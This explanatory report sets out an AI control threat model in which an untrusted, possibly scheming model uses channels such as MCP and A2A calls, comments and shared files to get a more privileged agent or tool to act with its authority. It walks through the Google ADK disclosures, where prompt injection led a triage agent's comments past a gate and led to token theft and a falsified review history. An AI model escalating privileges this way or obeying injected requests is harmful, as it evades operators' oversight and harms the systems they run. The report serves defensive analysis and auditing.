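# When an untrusted AI exploits a trusted AI's interfaces: a threat model for AI control

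## What is the threat, and why can a trusted component be misused?

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task over several steps and acts through software tools. The model only produces text. A surrounding program turns that text into actions and returns the outcomes to the model as input for planning its next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) calls this program the harness. A tool is anything the harness can run for the model, such as a database query, a file operation, an email account or a payment. The model receives a list of tools with descriptions, writes a structured call to one of them, and gets the result back as text.

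*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share built to take actions. Most tools need permission to work, usually in the form of a credential (a key or token) that the harness presents to the service. Operators have good reason to give some agents more permissions than others, since an agent that answers questions about a product manual does not need to be able to issue refunds.

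Agents also affect each other. Reid and colleagues consulted companies up to mid-2026 and found that few had deliberately connected agents across their business. But coding products already start worker agents to handle parts of a task, and agents that serve different employees can interact through shared documents, calendars and code.

AI control is the part of AI safety concerned with measures that should remain effective even if the AI system they govern is working against its operators. It assumes only that the operators cannot rule out that a given model is scheming (covertly pursuing aims they would reject).

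An obvious measure of this kind is to give such a model few permissions. This limits what the model can do directly, but the model can still get an action it lacks permission for done if another part of the system has that permission and acts on the model's messages.

### The four parts of the threat

The threat needs four things to be in place:

- An untrusted model, meaning one whose operators cannot rule out that it is scheming.
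- A privileged component, which is a model or an ordinary program with permissions that its callers lack.
- An interface between them. Any channel will do if one component's output becomes the other's input: a tool call, a comment, a shared file, a message.
- A resource that only the privileged component can reach.

A small household example comes from *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026). The system contains a web search agent, which a third party supplied, and an agent that runs a smart lock. The search agent has no access to the tool that unlocks the front door. It can, however, broadcast messages that the other agents read, and the lock agent acts on one of them and opens the door. Nobody stole a credential or broke the lock agent's software. The lock agent used its own permission in the ordinary way, and no check asked whether the search agent was entitled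 to have the door opened. (The malice here came from whoever configured the search agent, not from any aim of the model's own. The lock agent's side of the exchange would look the same either way.)

Computer security has a name for the lock agent's position: it is a confused deputy, a privileged component that a less privileged one leads into misusing its authority. The search agent has achieved privilege escalation, since it obtained the effect of a permission that nobody granted it. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) gives a formal definition that fits the four parts closely. Let $U$ be the requester, $D$ the deputy, and $(o, r)$ a right $r$ over an object $o$. A confused deputy occurs when

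1. $(o, r) \notin Priv(U)$: the requester lacks the right,
2. $(o, r) \in Priv(D)$: the deputy has it,
3. $U$ sends $D$ a request, and
4. $D$ exercises $(o, r)$ as a consequence of that request.

Taken literally, these conditions are too broad, because many useful services meet all four every time they run. For example, a program that lets people change their own passwords uses its own authority to write, at their request, to a file they cannot access directly. Nobody regards that as a breach, because it is the program's purpose. The difference between the password program and the lock agent lies in the policy on who may have what done for them, and in whether anything in the system applies that policy before the act.

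### Knowing who asked is not enough

Authentication establishes who sent a request, while authorization decides whether the system should carry out that particular request for that sender. Surapani and colleagues complain that people often conflate the two. The difference matters here because a system can identify a sender correctly and still carry out a request it should have refused.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who, properly logged in, asks a company's agent for everyone's salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does because it performs administrative tasks there. If the agent runs the query, authorization has failed even though authentication worked. According to the paper, the agent should have acted with the employee's permissions instead of its own. That is a good default, and it would also have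 kept the front door shut. But it can't apply in every case, because it would also stop the password program from doing its job.

Sometimes authentication fails. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes a case where an attacker has compromised an agent with few privileges, which then forges a message that an agent with more privileges accepts as legitimate. Cryptographic signatures would help against this kind of forgery, but not in the salaries example, where the request really did come from the apparent sender.

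Authorization is harder to check when a request passes through several agents. Surapani and colleagues describe a chain that runs from a human user through the organisation that deploys the system, a main agent that plans the work, and sub-agents that do parts of it, to the tool that acts. The main agent may summarise the task and pass on only part of it. By the time a call reaches the tool, its valid credential may identify the running program but not the person or the task, so the tool has no way to check what the user originally allowed.

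### Two meanings of "trusted"

In AI control, a trusted model is one that its operators judge unlikely to scheme. The word has an older meaning in computer security, where a component is trusted if the system's security depends on it, so that its failure could break the security policy. An email server that holds a whole company's correspondence is trusted in this sense even if its code is full of bugs, because the word describes how much damage the component could do. Reid and colleagues similarly distinguish trust, a stance that one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, the property that would justify that stance.

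A component can be trusted in one of these two senses without being trusted in the other. Operators may judge a model harmless and give it no permissions, or give wide permissions to a model they have hardly examined. It is dangerous to assume that a component trusted in either sense will do the right thing with whatever reaches it. A judgement about scheming concerns what a model would do in pursuit of its own aims, and a grant of authority concerns what it is able to do. Resistance to misleading input is a separate property that needs its own evidence. If operators judge a model unlikely to scheme because it isn't capable enough, that may even be a reason to doubt its resistance, because a less capable model could be easier to mislead.

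Surapani and colleagues reach the same conclusion without worrying about scheming. They assume that language models are not malicious but are unreliable at deciding what they are allowed to do, so a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision and never the decision itself. AI control assumes that the untrusted model may be malicious, but it can share their view of the privileged model.

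### Hardy's compiler

The idea of a confused deputy predates language models by decades. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells the original story, which took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute. The compiler was stored in a protected directory called SYSX. Customers could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The company had also modified the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file in SYSX called STAT. Ordinary users could not write in SYSX, so the operators gave the compiler a special licence to write files there.

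The company's billing records were also in SYSX, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

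Hardy then looks for the faulty part and has trouble finding one. The compiler could not refuse all file names in other directories, because people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. Nor could it have refused anything in SYSX, since that name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to the directory might legitimately want output there. A special rule for BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have to revise the compiler whenever the directory gained another. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong only later, when somebody else gave the compiler its licence. Foreseeing this would have required examining every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

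Hardy explains that the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from the user who ran it, for writing the debugging output, and from the operators, for recording the statistics, but it could not specify which it was using. Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its authorities, so the compiler could open the debugging file with the user's authority. A request to write debugging output to BILL would then fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and the repair did not cover the system's other kinds of permission besides file access. The general rules for opening a file had also become so complicated that Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down.

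The compiler in the story need not be malicious or even badly written, and it isn't clear that the user meant any harm.

### Ambient authority and the capability answer

The licence in Hardy's story is an example of ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program does, no matter who prompted it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens automatically for anyone allowed through. Ordinary Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file and an operation without presenting a particular credential, and the system allows or refuses the request.

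This causes no trouble as long as a program works for one party. A program that works for two can use one party's permission on a resource the other named, because the name and the permission arrive separately. At Tymshare, the user supplied a name, the operators had supplied a permission, and the compiler combined them. Miller and colleagues insist that all of the compiler's access was legitimate. It used that access for the wrong purpose, so auditing the list of permissions would not have revealed the fault.

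Hardy's preferred alternative is the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorizes its holder to use it. In a capability system, the operators would give the compiler a capability for STAT and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file. The compiler would use the first capability to write statistics and the second to write debugging output, and would never handle a file name. A user with no right to write to BILL would have no capability for it to give the compiler, and so would have no way to express the request that destroyed the billing records.

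Miller and colleagues claim that where designation and authority are inseparable, the common form of the problem, in which someone names a resource they should not reach, "simply cannot occur". They are more careful about the general case. A program that holds many capabilities can still try each one until one works, which puts it back in the compiler's position. To stay safe, it has to remember what each capability is for. Hardy also warns that systems that added capabilities to the traditional mechanisms sometimes ended up with the drawbacks of both.

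Most agents today use an arrangement much closer to Tymshare's. An ordinary API key works for anyone who holds it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the service receiving the key cannot distinguish the intended agent's calls from those made by a compromised agent or triggered by planted text. Websites use more refined tokens to let one application act for a user. These tokens limit the scope of what the application can do, but a scope such as "may send email" does not specify which task the email belongs to or who may receive it.

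The smart lock also shows where capabilities offer less protection. Suppose the lock agent permanently holds a capability for the front door. Another agent then only has to send a message requesting an action, and the lock agent supplies the authority. To get the protection that Hardy had in mind, the lock agent would have to hold no capability for the door until somebody entitled to open it passed one along with the request. Alternatively, the search agent would have to be unable to message the lock agent, which is possible in the systems Miller and colleagues prefer because even sending a message there requires a capability. Both are possible, but neither looks much like a general assistant with standing access to a household's devices and an inbox that every other agent can write to.

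### What language models add

Hardy's compiler wrote statistics and debugging output in different places in its code, so a programmer could find each place and give it the right authority. A language model has no separate code for each purpose, and it receives the operator's instructions, the user's request, a web page and a message from another agent as one sequence of text. It then predicts what text should follow.

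This makes prompt injection possible. The term dates from 2022 and refers to text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, even though the text's author had no right to instruct the model. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that asks a model to score a candidate's CV. The candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may treat that sentence as a command, although the recruiters meant the whole CV as data.

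SQL injection is an older software problem that looks similar. An attacker types database commands into a form field, and the database runs them. Developers fixed this with queries that prevent the database engine from ever reading user input as a command. David C argues that no equivalent fix exists for current language models because they do not distinguish internally between instructions and data. Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to favour instructions from certain sources or by marking sections of the input as data, but neither measure creates that distinction inside the model. David C therefore proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and putting most of the effort into ordinary, non-AI limits on what it can do. His claim that the problem may never go away is based on how today's models work and is not a proof about every possible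 design, but it does not assume that models are weak.

Reid and colleagues give a different reason for the same susceptibility. Developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever is prompting them, so an agent tends to treat another agent's request as authorized. Better training could plausibly change that habit, but it would not by itself create the missing boundary between instructions and data.

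A sub-agent doing its job and an agent exceeding its authority can send identical requests. Whether a request is legitimate depends on who sent it and what the policy allows, which the text alone cannot establish. A privileged model that sees only the text has to guess, and a more intelligent model would guess better but still lack this information. The model therefore needs to receive the sender's identity and permissions with the message, through a channel that the sender cannot write to.

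This also means that requests between agents don't quite fit the usual picture of prompt injection, in which someone hides a command in content that shouldn't contain any. The lock agent was supposed to read messages from other agents, and the search agent might well have been entitled to ask it some things, such as whether the door was locked. A filter that looks for commands hidden in documents could let an open, polite request through.

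### Collusion and human attackers

Collusion is a similar threat, but in collusion the second model cooperates knowingly. Reid and colleagues use the word for agents with different owners that coordinate in ways their shared rules forbid, whether by open communication, by observing each other's behaviour or by covert signals. A confused deputy does not coordinate with anyone. The lock agent has no aim that the operators would reject, and it is doing roughly what they built it to do.

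The distinction affects which defenses work. If operators fear collusion, replacing the privileged model with one they have better reason to consider loyal helps. This may do nothing against confusion, since the loyal model can be just as easy to mislead. An authorization check that runs outside both models should help in either case. A log may not show whether the model colluded or was confused, because a model that helped on purpose can leave the same record as one that simply complied.

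The other related threat is an attack by a human outsider, which is the focus of most of the security literature. Surapani and colleagues list it separately from a compromised sub-agent that induces the main agent to step outside its task. In practice, both can use the same channel. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* reports that the front door also opens when the search agent is benign and an attacker has planted text in a page it retrieves. The lock agent receives much the same message and omits the same check.

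Experiments with human attackers are decent evidence about whether privileged components obey requests they should refuse, and a check that stops an outsider at the lock agent should stop the untrusted model there too. The experiments provide very little evidence about whether a model would start such an attempt without a human behind it. They may also understate how well the attempt would work. An outsider has to plant text somewhere and hope that an agent reads it, while an untrusted model inside the system already has a legitimate channel to the privileged component and may see the replies. David C expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, and suggests watching for failed tool calls as an early sign. That seems sound for outsiders, but an agent at work probably produces many failed calls for innocent reasons, so its operators would have a harder time picking out the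 ones that matter.

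## How does one agent's message become an action with another's authority?

Five kinds of channel commonly connect an untrusted model to components with more permissions: delegation by an orchestrator, tool calls, messages between separately built agents, comments and tickets that start automated workflows, and shared files, memory or credentials. These channels differ a lot in how much information they give the receiving component about who made a request. When a request carries a credential, ordinary software has usually attached it after the model wrote the text, so the credential is not evidence of why the model made the request.

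### Delegation by an orchestrator

An orchestrator is an agent that splits up a task and gives the parts to other agents. Within a single product, it often hands over each part as text alone. The harness starts a sub-agent, passes it the written assignment, and runs its tool calls with whatever credentials the developers configured. No widely used specification governs this step, so the sub-agent can learn where an assignment originally came from only if the developers built a way to pass on that information.

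*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, uses the term "unverified task propagation" for the resulting failure, in which components pass tasks along without validating their origin, scope or intent.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five other government agencies, describes a hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and can change contracts and approve payments through the agent. The audit log records these as the actions of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

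A sub-agent's report also becomes input to the orchestrator, which often has more permissions than the sub-agent. If the sub-agent is an untrusted model and the orchestrator is a trusted one, the report is the interface to worry about. It is probably also the interface that developers are least likely to think of as a request.

### Tool calls over the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting models to tools. The application that runs the model contains an MCP client. Each tool provider runs an MCP server, which receives structured calls and returns results. The server often holds the key to the database or account behind the tool, so it is a privileged component even when it is an ordinary program.

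A call can carry two kinds of identity. One is the client's name and version. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the July 2026 revision, says clients should now send these with every request. Nothing in the protocol verifies the name. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) describes it as self-reported and meant for display, logging and debugging, and advises implementers not to rely on it for security decisions.

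The other is an access token, a credential that a separate authorization server issues, usually after asking the user for consent. Only the token could support a security decision, but the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorization optional. A web-based server that follows the scheme must validate each token and confirm that the authorization server issued it for that MCP server. Without this check, a token issued for one service could work at another. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, describes the July revision as current in September 2026 and lists the check among requirements that are "still widely omitted".

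Many MCP servers require no credentials. Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026) reports a measurement by Zhou and colleagues, who identified 7,973 live remote MCP servers in May 2026 and found that 40.55% (about 3,200) exposed tools without authentication. Some of these presumably offer nothing worth protecting, so this isn't a count of vulnerabilities. But the specification lets any server omit authentication, and a server's purpose can change. The NSA guide gives the example of a simple weather server deployed without restrictions and later repurposed to handle sensitive data.

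An MCP server that calls another service must not forward the token it received from the client. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires it to use a separate token, issued by that service's own authorization server. The protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that forwarding would let clients bypass the MCP server's controls and would put misleading identities in the logs. The rule seems right as far as stolen tokens go, but it also means that the other service treats the MCP server as its client and may not be able to tell which agent made the request. The MCP server therefore has to make any decision that depends on the original caller, and its developers have to write that logic themselves.

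The same guidance uses "confused deputy" for a narrower problem than the one in Hardy's story. An MCP server may act as a proxy that presents a single identity to an outside service for all its clients. If the outside service stores a user's consent to the proxy, a new client can benefit from consent that the user gave for a different client. Proxies must therefore record which clients each user has approved and check that record before contacting the outside service. This check doesn't stop an approved client whose model requests something it shouldn't have.

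Servers that run on the user's own machine instead take credentials from their environment, the settings they receive at start-up, and a single process can serve several unrelated tasks. The Model Context Protocol overview warns against assuming that requests on one connection belong to the same conversation. So a task that reads strangers' emails and a task that handles the company's accounts could use the same process with the same credentials, unless the deployer separates them.

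Permissions can also build up during a task. If a token doesn't cover an operation, the server can reply with the scopes (named bundles of permissions) that the operation needs. The client should then request a new token that covers both these scopes and the ones it requested earlier. This spares the user repeated interruptions, but an agent may finish a long task with much more authority than it had at the start.

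The NSA guide predates the July revision, which removed sessions, so its criticism that the protocol does not tie a session to an identity is out of date. The underlying objection still applies, because many implementations omit authentication, and those that include it often fail to distinguish between permissions, such as permission to read a record and permission to delete it.

### Messages over the Agent2Agent protocol

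The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard for communication between agents that may come from different vendors and do not share their memory, tools or plans. It reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026. The calling side is the client, and the agent that does the work is the server. The A2A Protocol's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents* treats remote agents as standard web applications, so the client's credentials travel in the headers of the web request, outside the message that the server's model reads. The headers are a good place for credentials because the client's model cannot write there, but the server's model gets no information about who is calling unless its harness passes it on.

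A2A is stricter than MCP about authentication. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires servers to reject requests with missing or invalid credentials and to refuse authenticated clients that lack the required permissions. The refusal must not reveal whether a resource exists if the client isn't allowed to see it. *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity software for agents, adds that servers must check authorization on every operation. But A2A does not define who should be allowed to do what.

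The operations that servers have to check are generic, such as sending a message or cancelling a task, and none corresponds to restarting a payment service or issuing a refund. A server can publish an Agent Card, which lists its skills and the permissions each one requires, but a request has no field for naming the skill, so the receiving agent has to infer from free text what the caller is requesting. AGNTCY points out that a program enforcing policy between two A2A agents has no skill name to look up, whereas an MCP call at least names the tool.

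An extension to the protocol could let the caller declare the operation it wants. AGNTCY would allow this only if a declaration can narrow but not widen what the caller may do. Otherwise a caller could gain authority just by claiming it. As of August 2026, nobody had registered such an extension.

Version 1.0 of the protocol lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorization. If its caller is another agent working for somebody else, that agent can pause its own task too and pass the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. The protocol doesn't specify what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. But an agent may not treat the pause itself as authorization, and it may not assume that a credential obtained during the pause covers later messages in the same task. A deployer who overlooks the second rule could turn one approval into a standing permission.

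According to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026), operators of such a system still have to validate credentials, decide which Agent Cards to trust, tie each customer's space to authenticated callers, and restrict which remote agents are reachable.

Agent Cards can carry a signature, which lets the client confirm which internet domain published the card. The client still can't tell from the domain alone who is answerable for the agent or how it will behave. *When AI agents interact* (Solomon, 2026) describes open environments as having "no way to verify who's on the other side", which is slightly too strong where cards are signed.

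### Comments and tickets that start workflows

Many organisations run automated jobs when somebody posts a comment or opens a ticket. On the code-hosting site GitHub, for example, a repository's owners can set a workflow to run whenever a comment appears. The event that starts the workflow identifies the commenter's account and its relationship to the repository, such as owner, member or outside contributor, but the workflow runs with the repository's credentials. Whoever writes the workflow decides whether it checks the commenter's status first, and no common protocol such as MCP or A2A requires this check.

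A genuine account name can still mislead readers about who wrote a message. When an agent comments through an employee's account, its words appear under the employee's name, and so does any text it copies from a stranger's bug report.

The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical system that triages customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds another company's scheduling component and grants it broad access at start-up. When an attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on stored authorization decisions. The attacker can therefore use account-management functions that should have required a fresh check each time, and then reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. In another example, someone outside the IT department makes an ordinary request for security updates but also asks for firewall logs to be deleted. The update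 agent does both because its own permissions allow it.

### Shared files, memory and credentials

An agent can affect another without sending it a message, by writing a file that the other later reads and acts on. Operating systems generally record a file's owner, but a tool that reads the file for a model often returns only the contents. The same problem affects agent memory, the notes that agents save for later tasks. If the notes lack provenance (a record of where each piece of text originated), a privileged model cannot distinguish its own earlier conclusions from text the untrusted model left there.

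The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a version of this problem too. It no longer has sessions, so a server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping cart, gives the client an identifier to send back next time. Another party might obtain or guess that identifier, so MCP's guidance forbids servers from treating possession of it as authentication and recommends tying it to the verified user.

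Shared credentials are worse because an agent that holds the same key as a more privileged agent has that agent's permissions and doesn't need a deputy to act for it. The Australian Signals Directorate says an impersonator can steal and use keys that several agents share or that never change.

### Why a valid sender identity is not enough

Even if a deployer closes these gaps and verifies the sender of every request, the sender may be relaying someone else's request. An A2A client by definition acts for a user or another system, and its credential does not show which parts of a message came from whom. For example, a well-behaved agent that summarises a stranger's bug report can pass on the stranger's requests under its own credential.

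Developers could record more of the chain. AGNTCY sketches a credential that would name the user, two agents acting in turn on the user's behalf, the task, and one permitted action on one resource, such as restarting a particular service. Its software does not issue such credentials yet. The credential would stop an agent that has permission to restart one service from restarting another. But it could not establish that the restart serves the user's purpose, because that purpose exists only as free-form prose, which the service at the end of the chain cannot check a call against.

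The sender may also be the untrusted model itself. Identity checks then succeed, because the model is the agent it appears to be and its operator issued its credentials. AGNTCY separates the question of where an agent's identity document came from and the question of whether to trust its issuer. Here even full trust in the issuer wouldn't help, because the issuer is the operator, who doesn't know whether the model is scheming.

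### Calculating an agent's reach

An agent's own list of permissions is therefore a poor guide to what it can bring about. A simple audit starts by drawing the system as a graph. Each component $v$ is a node with a set of permissions $P(v)$. Draw an edge from $a$ to $b$ if $b$ acts on $a$'s messages with $b$'s own authority. Write $a \to^* b$ if a path of zero or more edges leads from $a$ to $b$. The reach of $a$ is the union of the permissions of every component it can get to:

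$$R(a) = \bigcup_{b \,:\, a \to^* b} P(b)$$

An agent's reach includes its own permissions, because paths of zero edges count. The remainder, $R(a) \setminus P(a)$, is what the agent could obtain only through others. This is the part to examine for anything the operators would not have granted directly.

An auditor can find the edges by listing, for each component, everything that can put text into its input, including files, comments and sub-agents' reports. For each source, the auditor asks whether anything outside the model checks the requester's permissions before the component acts. If nothing does, the edge belongs in the graph.

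Suppose a software team has a triage agent that is allowed to read bug reports and comment on them. A repair agent has the same permissions and may also edit code and open pull requests (proposals to merge a change). A release tool may publish new versions. The repair agent acts on the triage agent's comments, and the release tool acts on the repair agent's messages.

| Component | Own permissions | Reach with both edges | Reach without triage → repair | Reach without repair → release |
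|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage agent | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Repair agent | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Release tool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The triage agent's reach grows from two permissions to five: read, comment, edit code, open pull requests and publish. Nobody decided that it should be able to publish software. A reviewer who checked each edge separately might have found both sensible, since repair agents are supposed to act on bug reports and release tools to publish finished work.

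It can be quicker to follow the edges backwards from the few permissions that could do serious harm. In this example, the components with a path to publishing are the repair agent and the triage agent, so both need as much scrutiny as the release tool. (Removing edges, or narrowing what passes along them, is a matter for the defences.)

Shared storage makes the graph grow quickly. If ten agents can all write to a folder, and each reads it and acts on the contents with its own authority, there are 90 edges between them. Each agent's reach is then everything any of the ten can do.

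This model is limited because it treats permissions as all or nothing, whereas a release tool might publish only code that has passed certain tests. It also counts permission to read data, although the requester benefits from that only if the data somehow reaches it.

The edges are also probabilistic when the receiving component is a language model. Suppose, again for illustration, that the repair agent complies with an improper request half the time and that one in five of the resulting changes gets published. If these events are independent, a single attempt succeeds with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1$. Independence is doubtful, since whatever gets a request past one component may help it past the next. The untrusted model may also be able to retry. Over twenty independent attempts, the probability of at least one success would be $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, so a low success rate per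 attempt isn't very reassuring unless something limits the number of attempts.

Missing edges are a bigger concern, because agents can affect each other in many small ways that no diagram records. For instance, one agent might read an error log that another can write to. Permissions also change. According to the NSA, an MCP server that users have already approved can often gain capabilities or access to new data without further approval. The calculation therefore overstates the danger where components usually refuse, and understates it where the map is incomplete or old.

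### Where published taxonomies place the threat

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software security risks, published a top ten list for agentic applications in December 2025. Two of its categories cover most of this threat. *Identity and Privilege Abuse* concerns agents that gain authority through delegation, inherited roles or misplaced trust, and it includes the confused deputy. *Insecure Inter-Agent Communication* concerns messages sent between agents without adequate authentication, integrity protection or validation.

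The first category fits better when an untrusted model makes requests under its own name, because nobody has forged or altered a message. A forged request from a less privileged agent would belong in both categories. The list has a separate category, *Rogue Agents*, for agents that depart from their intended function. An organisation that assigned each category to a different team could easily miss an attack that combines them.

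*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) gives a much longer list of risks, written in response to a US government request for information. Generative AI drafted about 1,700 candidate threats from a description of multi-agent systems, and a certified professional reviewed them. The final list groups the risks into 193 main items in nine categories. The confused deputy problem falls under at least three of them: Agent-Tool Coupling, Identity and Provenance, and Trust Exploitation.

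The paper then scores 16 security frameworks against the list on a three-point scale. OWASP's agentic work ranks first, with 65.3% coverage. The paper also reports that no framework covers a majority of any single category. These two results are hard to reconcile unless the percentage is a share of the maximum score. In that case, 65.3% is an average of about 1.96 out of 3, just below the 2 that the paper treats as the expected minimum. The scores measure only how thoroughly existing guidance discusses the items on the list, so they can't be used to estimate how often the failures happen.

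Some of the items are useful for an audit. One concerns approval screens that show a person the first agent's general intention but hide that a second agent will call a payment service and a third will change a financial database. On a reach graph, the person approving is another component that acts on messages with its own authority, and an incomplete summary can mislead them. Another item concerns agents that execute calls using parameters prepared by other agents. The executing agent may lack the context to notice a mistake.

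Nguyen and colleagues also list privilege escalation through delegation, but the figure they cite for it is weak evidence. It comes from benchmarks in which agents with too many tools chose the wrong one up to 50% of the time, a result they suggest applies "directionally" to delegation between agents. Choosing the wrong tool by mistake is a different failure from obeying a request that the sender had no right to make, and a model could rarely do one but often do the other.

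## What happened in the documented cases between deployed agents?

Between September 2025 and August 2026, security researchers published four disclosures in which one agent used another's authority to get something done. They concern Google's agents on a public code repository, ServiceNow's agents in its help-desk software, two agents that researchers built to test a protocol, and commercial coding assistants running on the same computer. Three of the four come from companies that sell protection against such attacks, which is a reason to treat their judgements of severity with some care. The behaviour itself is less doubtful, since neither Google nor ServiceNow disputed it.

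### Google's triage agent and the maintainers' agent

Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is software for building agents. Its Python version is in a public GitHub repository, adk-python, where anyone can report an issue or open a pull request. By mid-2026, agents were doing some of the routine work there. Lisichkin (2026) examined these agents for the company Pillar Security in *I'll Just Call You*.

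A triage agent read incoming pull requests. It had three tools, which fetched a request's details, added labels and posted comments. The project's maintainers could also start other agents, built on Google's Gemini models, by addressing one in a comment, which became its instructions. These agents ran with a token that let them write to issues and pull requests but not push code.

The workflow that started the maintainers' agents checked the commenter's standing in the repository first, and ignored outsiders.

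It passed because the triage agent had an ordinary user account, adk-bot, instead of a separate bot identity. The account had collaborator status and a personal access token (a credential that lets a program act as that user), so everything the agent posted counted as a collaborator's comment. If text in a stranger's pull request led the agent to post a comment addressed to the maintainers' agent, that comment passed the gate. Authentication correctly identified adk-bot as the author, but the gate received no information about whose request the comment contained.

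Lisichkin calls the triage agent low-privileged, which is true only of its tools. The agent's account had much higher standing, and a tool that only posted comments was enough to use that standing.

He tested the idea in a replica of the repository's setup. His first attempt to manipulate the triage agent failed, but a later one worked, and the maintainers' agent then started and acted on his instructions. Another researcher had already induced the real triage agent to post text of his choosing, so that half of the chain had also been shown outside the replica. The maintainers' agent was supposed to be limited to a fixed set of GitHub operations, but its settings did not restrict its built-in tools. It could therefore also run commands on its host machine, where its token was readable.

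Lisichkin at first thought the token was rather weak. He then learned from another researcher's write-up that permission to write to issues includes permission to edit or delete what other people have written there. The token could also submit and dismiss reviews. In the replica, he used these permissions to alter the history of a malicious pull request so that it appeared to have gone through a review that never took place. Anyone who judges what an agent can do by the names of its permissions could underestimate it in the same way.

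Google refused to pay a reward because the token could not merge the change. Its panel replied that the attack "still requires a maintainer to take an action to merge", and that it does not pay for reports of software supply chain compromises that depend on deceiving a person. It gave Lisichkin an honourable mention instead. Google also told him that other internal processes would have prevented exploitation without further deception, and that it had hardened the repository. He reports that Google fixed the underlying problems but doesn't describe the changes.

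Google's answer is reasonable for a reward programme, which has to put a price on the damage an attack finally causes. Lisichkin credits human review and the rules that protect the main branch with keeping the repository safe. But Google did not claim that the gate had worked. A person who approves a merge also acts on messages, and the false review history was aimed at that person. Nobody tested it on a real maintainer, so we don't know whether it would have fooled one.

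### Google's code-writing agent

The weekend after Lisichkin's first discovery, Google added two more workflows to the repository, both using Antigravity, its software for building agents. One ran an analysis whenever an outside user opened or updated an issue or pull request, and posted the analysis on some of them. In the other, when a collaborator, member or maintainer commented on an issue to ask for a fix, an agent tried to write the code for it and opened a pull request.

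The code-writing agent's gate again depended on the commenter's status, and the analysis agent again posted as adk-bot. A stranger could therefore file an issue that led the analysis agent to request a fix, and the request would count as coming from a collaborator.

This time, a second check filtered the commands that the Antigravity agent could run. It rejected commands containing certain characters and allowed only two programs. But those programs could start others, and the filter did not cover the agent's tools for writing files. The two programs also ran with adk-bot's token, so a misled agent could misuse the account without evading the filter.

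Lisichkin recorded a demonstration of the whole chain, which started with an issue that any outsider could open and ended with the theft of the account's token. The machine that ran the code-writing agent also held a Google API key and a key to a Google Cloud service account (an account for programs).

It is hard to say how much damage this could have done. The workflow declared write access to the repository's contents, but that declaration applies only to the temporary token GitHub issues for each run, and the agent used adk-bot's long-lived token instead. Outsiders could not see that token's scope. Lisichkin thought it might cover only public repositories, and he could not tell whether it allowed pushing code to the main branch. His disclosure timeline, however, describes the token as "broadly scoped" in early July, which is hard to reconcile with that uncertainty. Google later confirmed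 part of the cloud key's scope. The key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for AI models, within a project dedicated to managing GitHub.

Google judged that the impact was reduced because code from the public repository goes through a further internal import and review before it reaches the codebase. That step would help against malicious code, but it wouldn't limit what somebody could do with a stolen cloud key.

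Lisichkin reported the problem on 5 June 2026. By 2 July he had confirmed that Google had removed the affected workflows, although adk-bot still had its token. Google confirmed a fix on 21 July but had not decided on a reward when he published in August.

It's unclear how much this second finding depends on one agent using another. The analysis workflow, which any outsider could trigger, already had adk-bot's token and cloud credentials in its environment, and Lisichkin writes that opening an issue was enough to run commands on the machine. If Google had repaired only the gate between the two agents, the agent that read strangers' text could still have reached the credentials.

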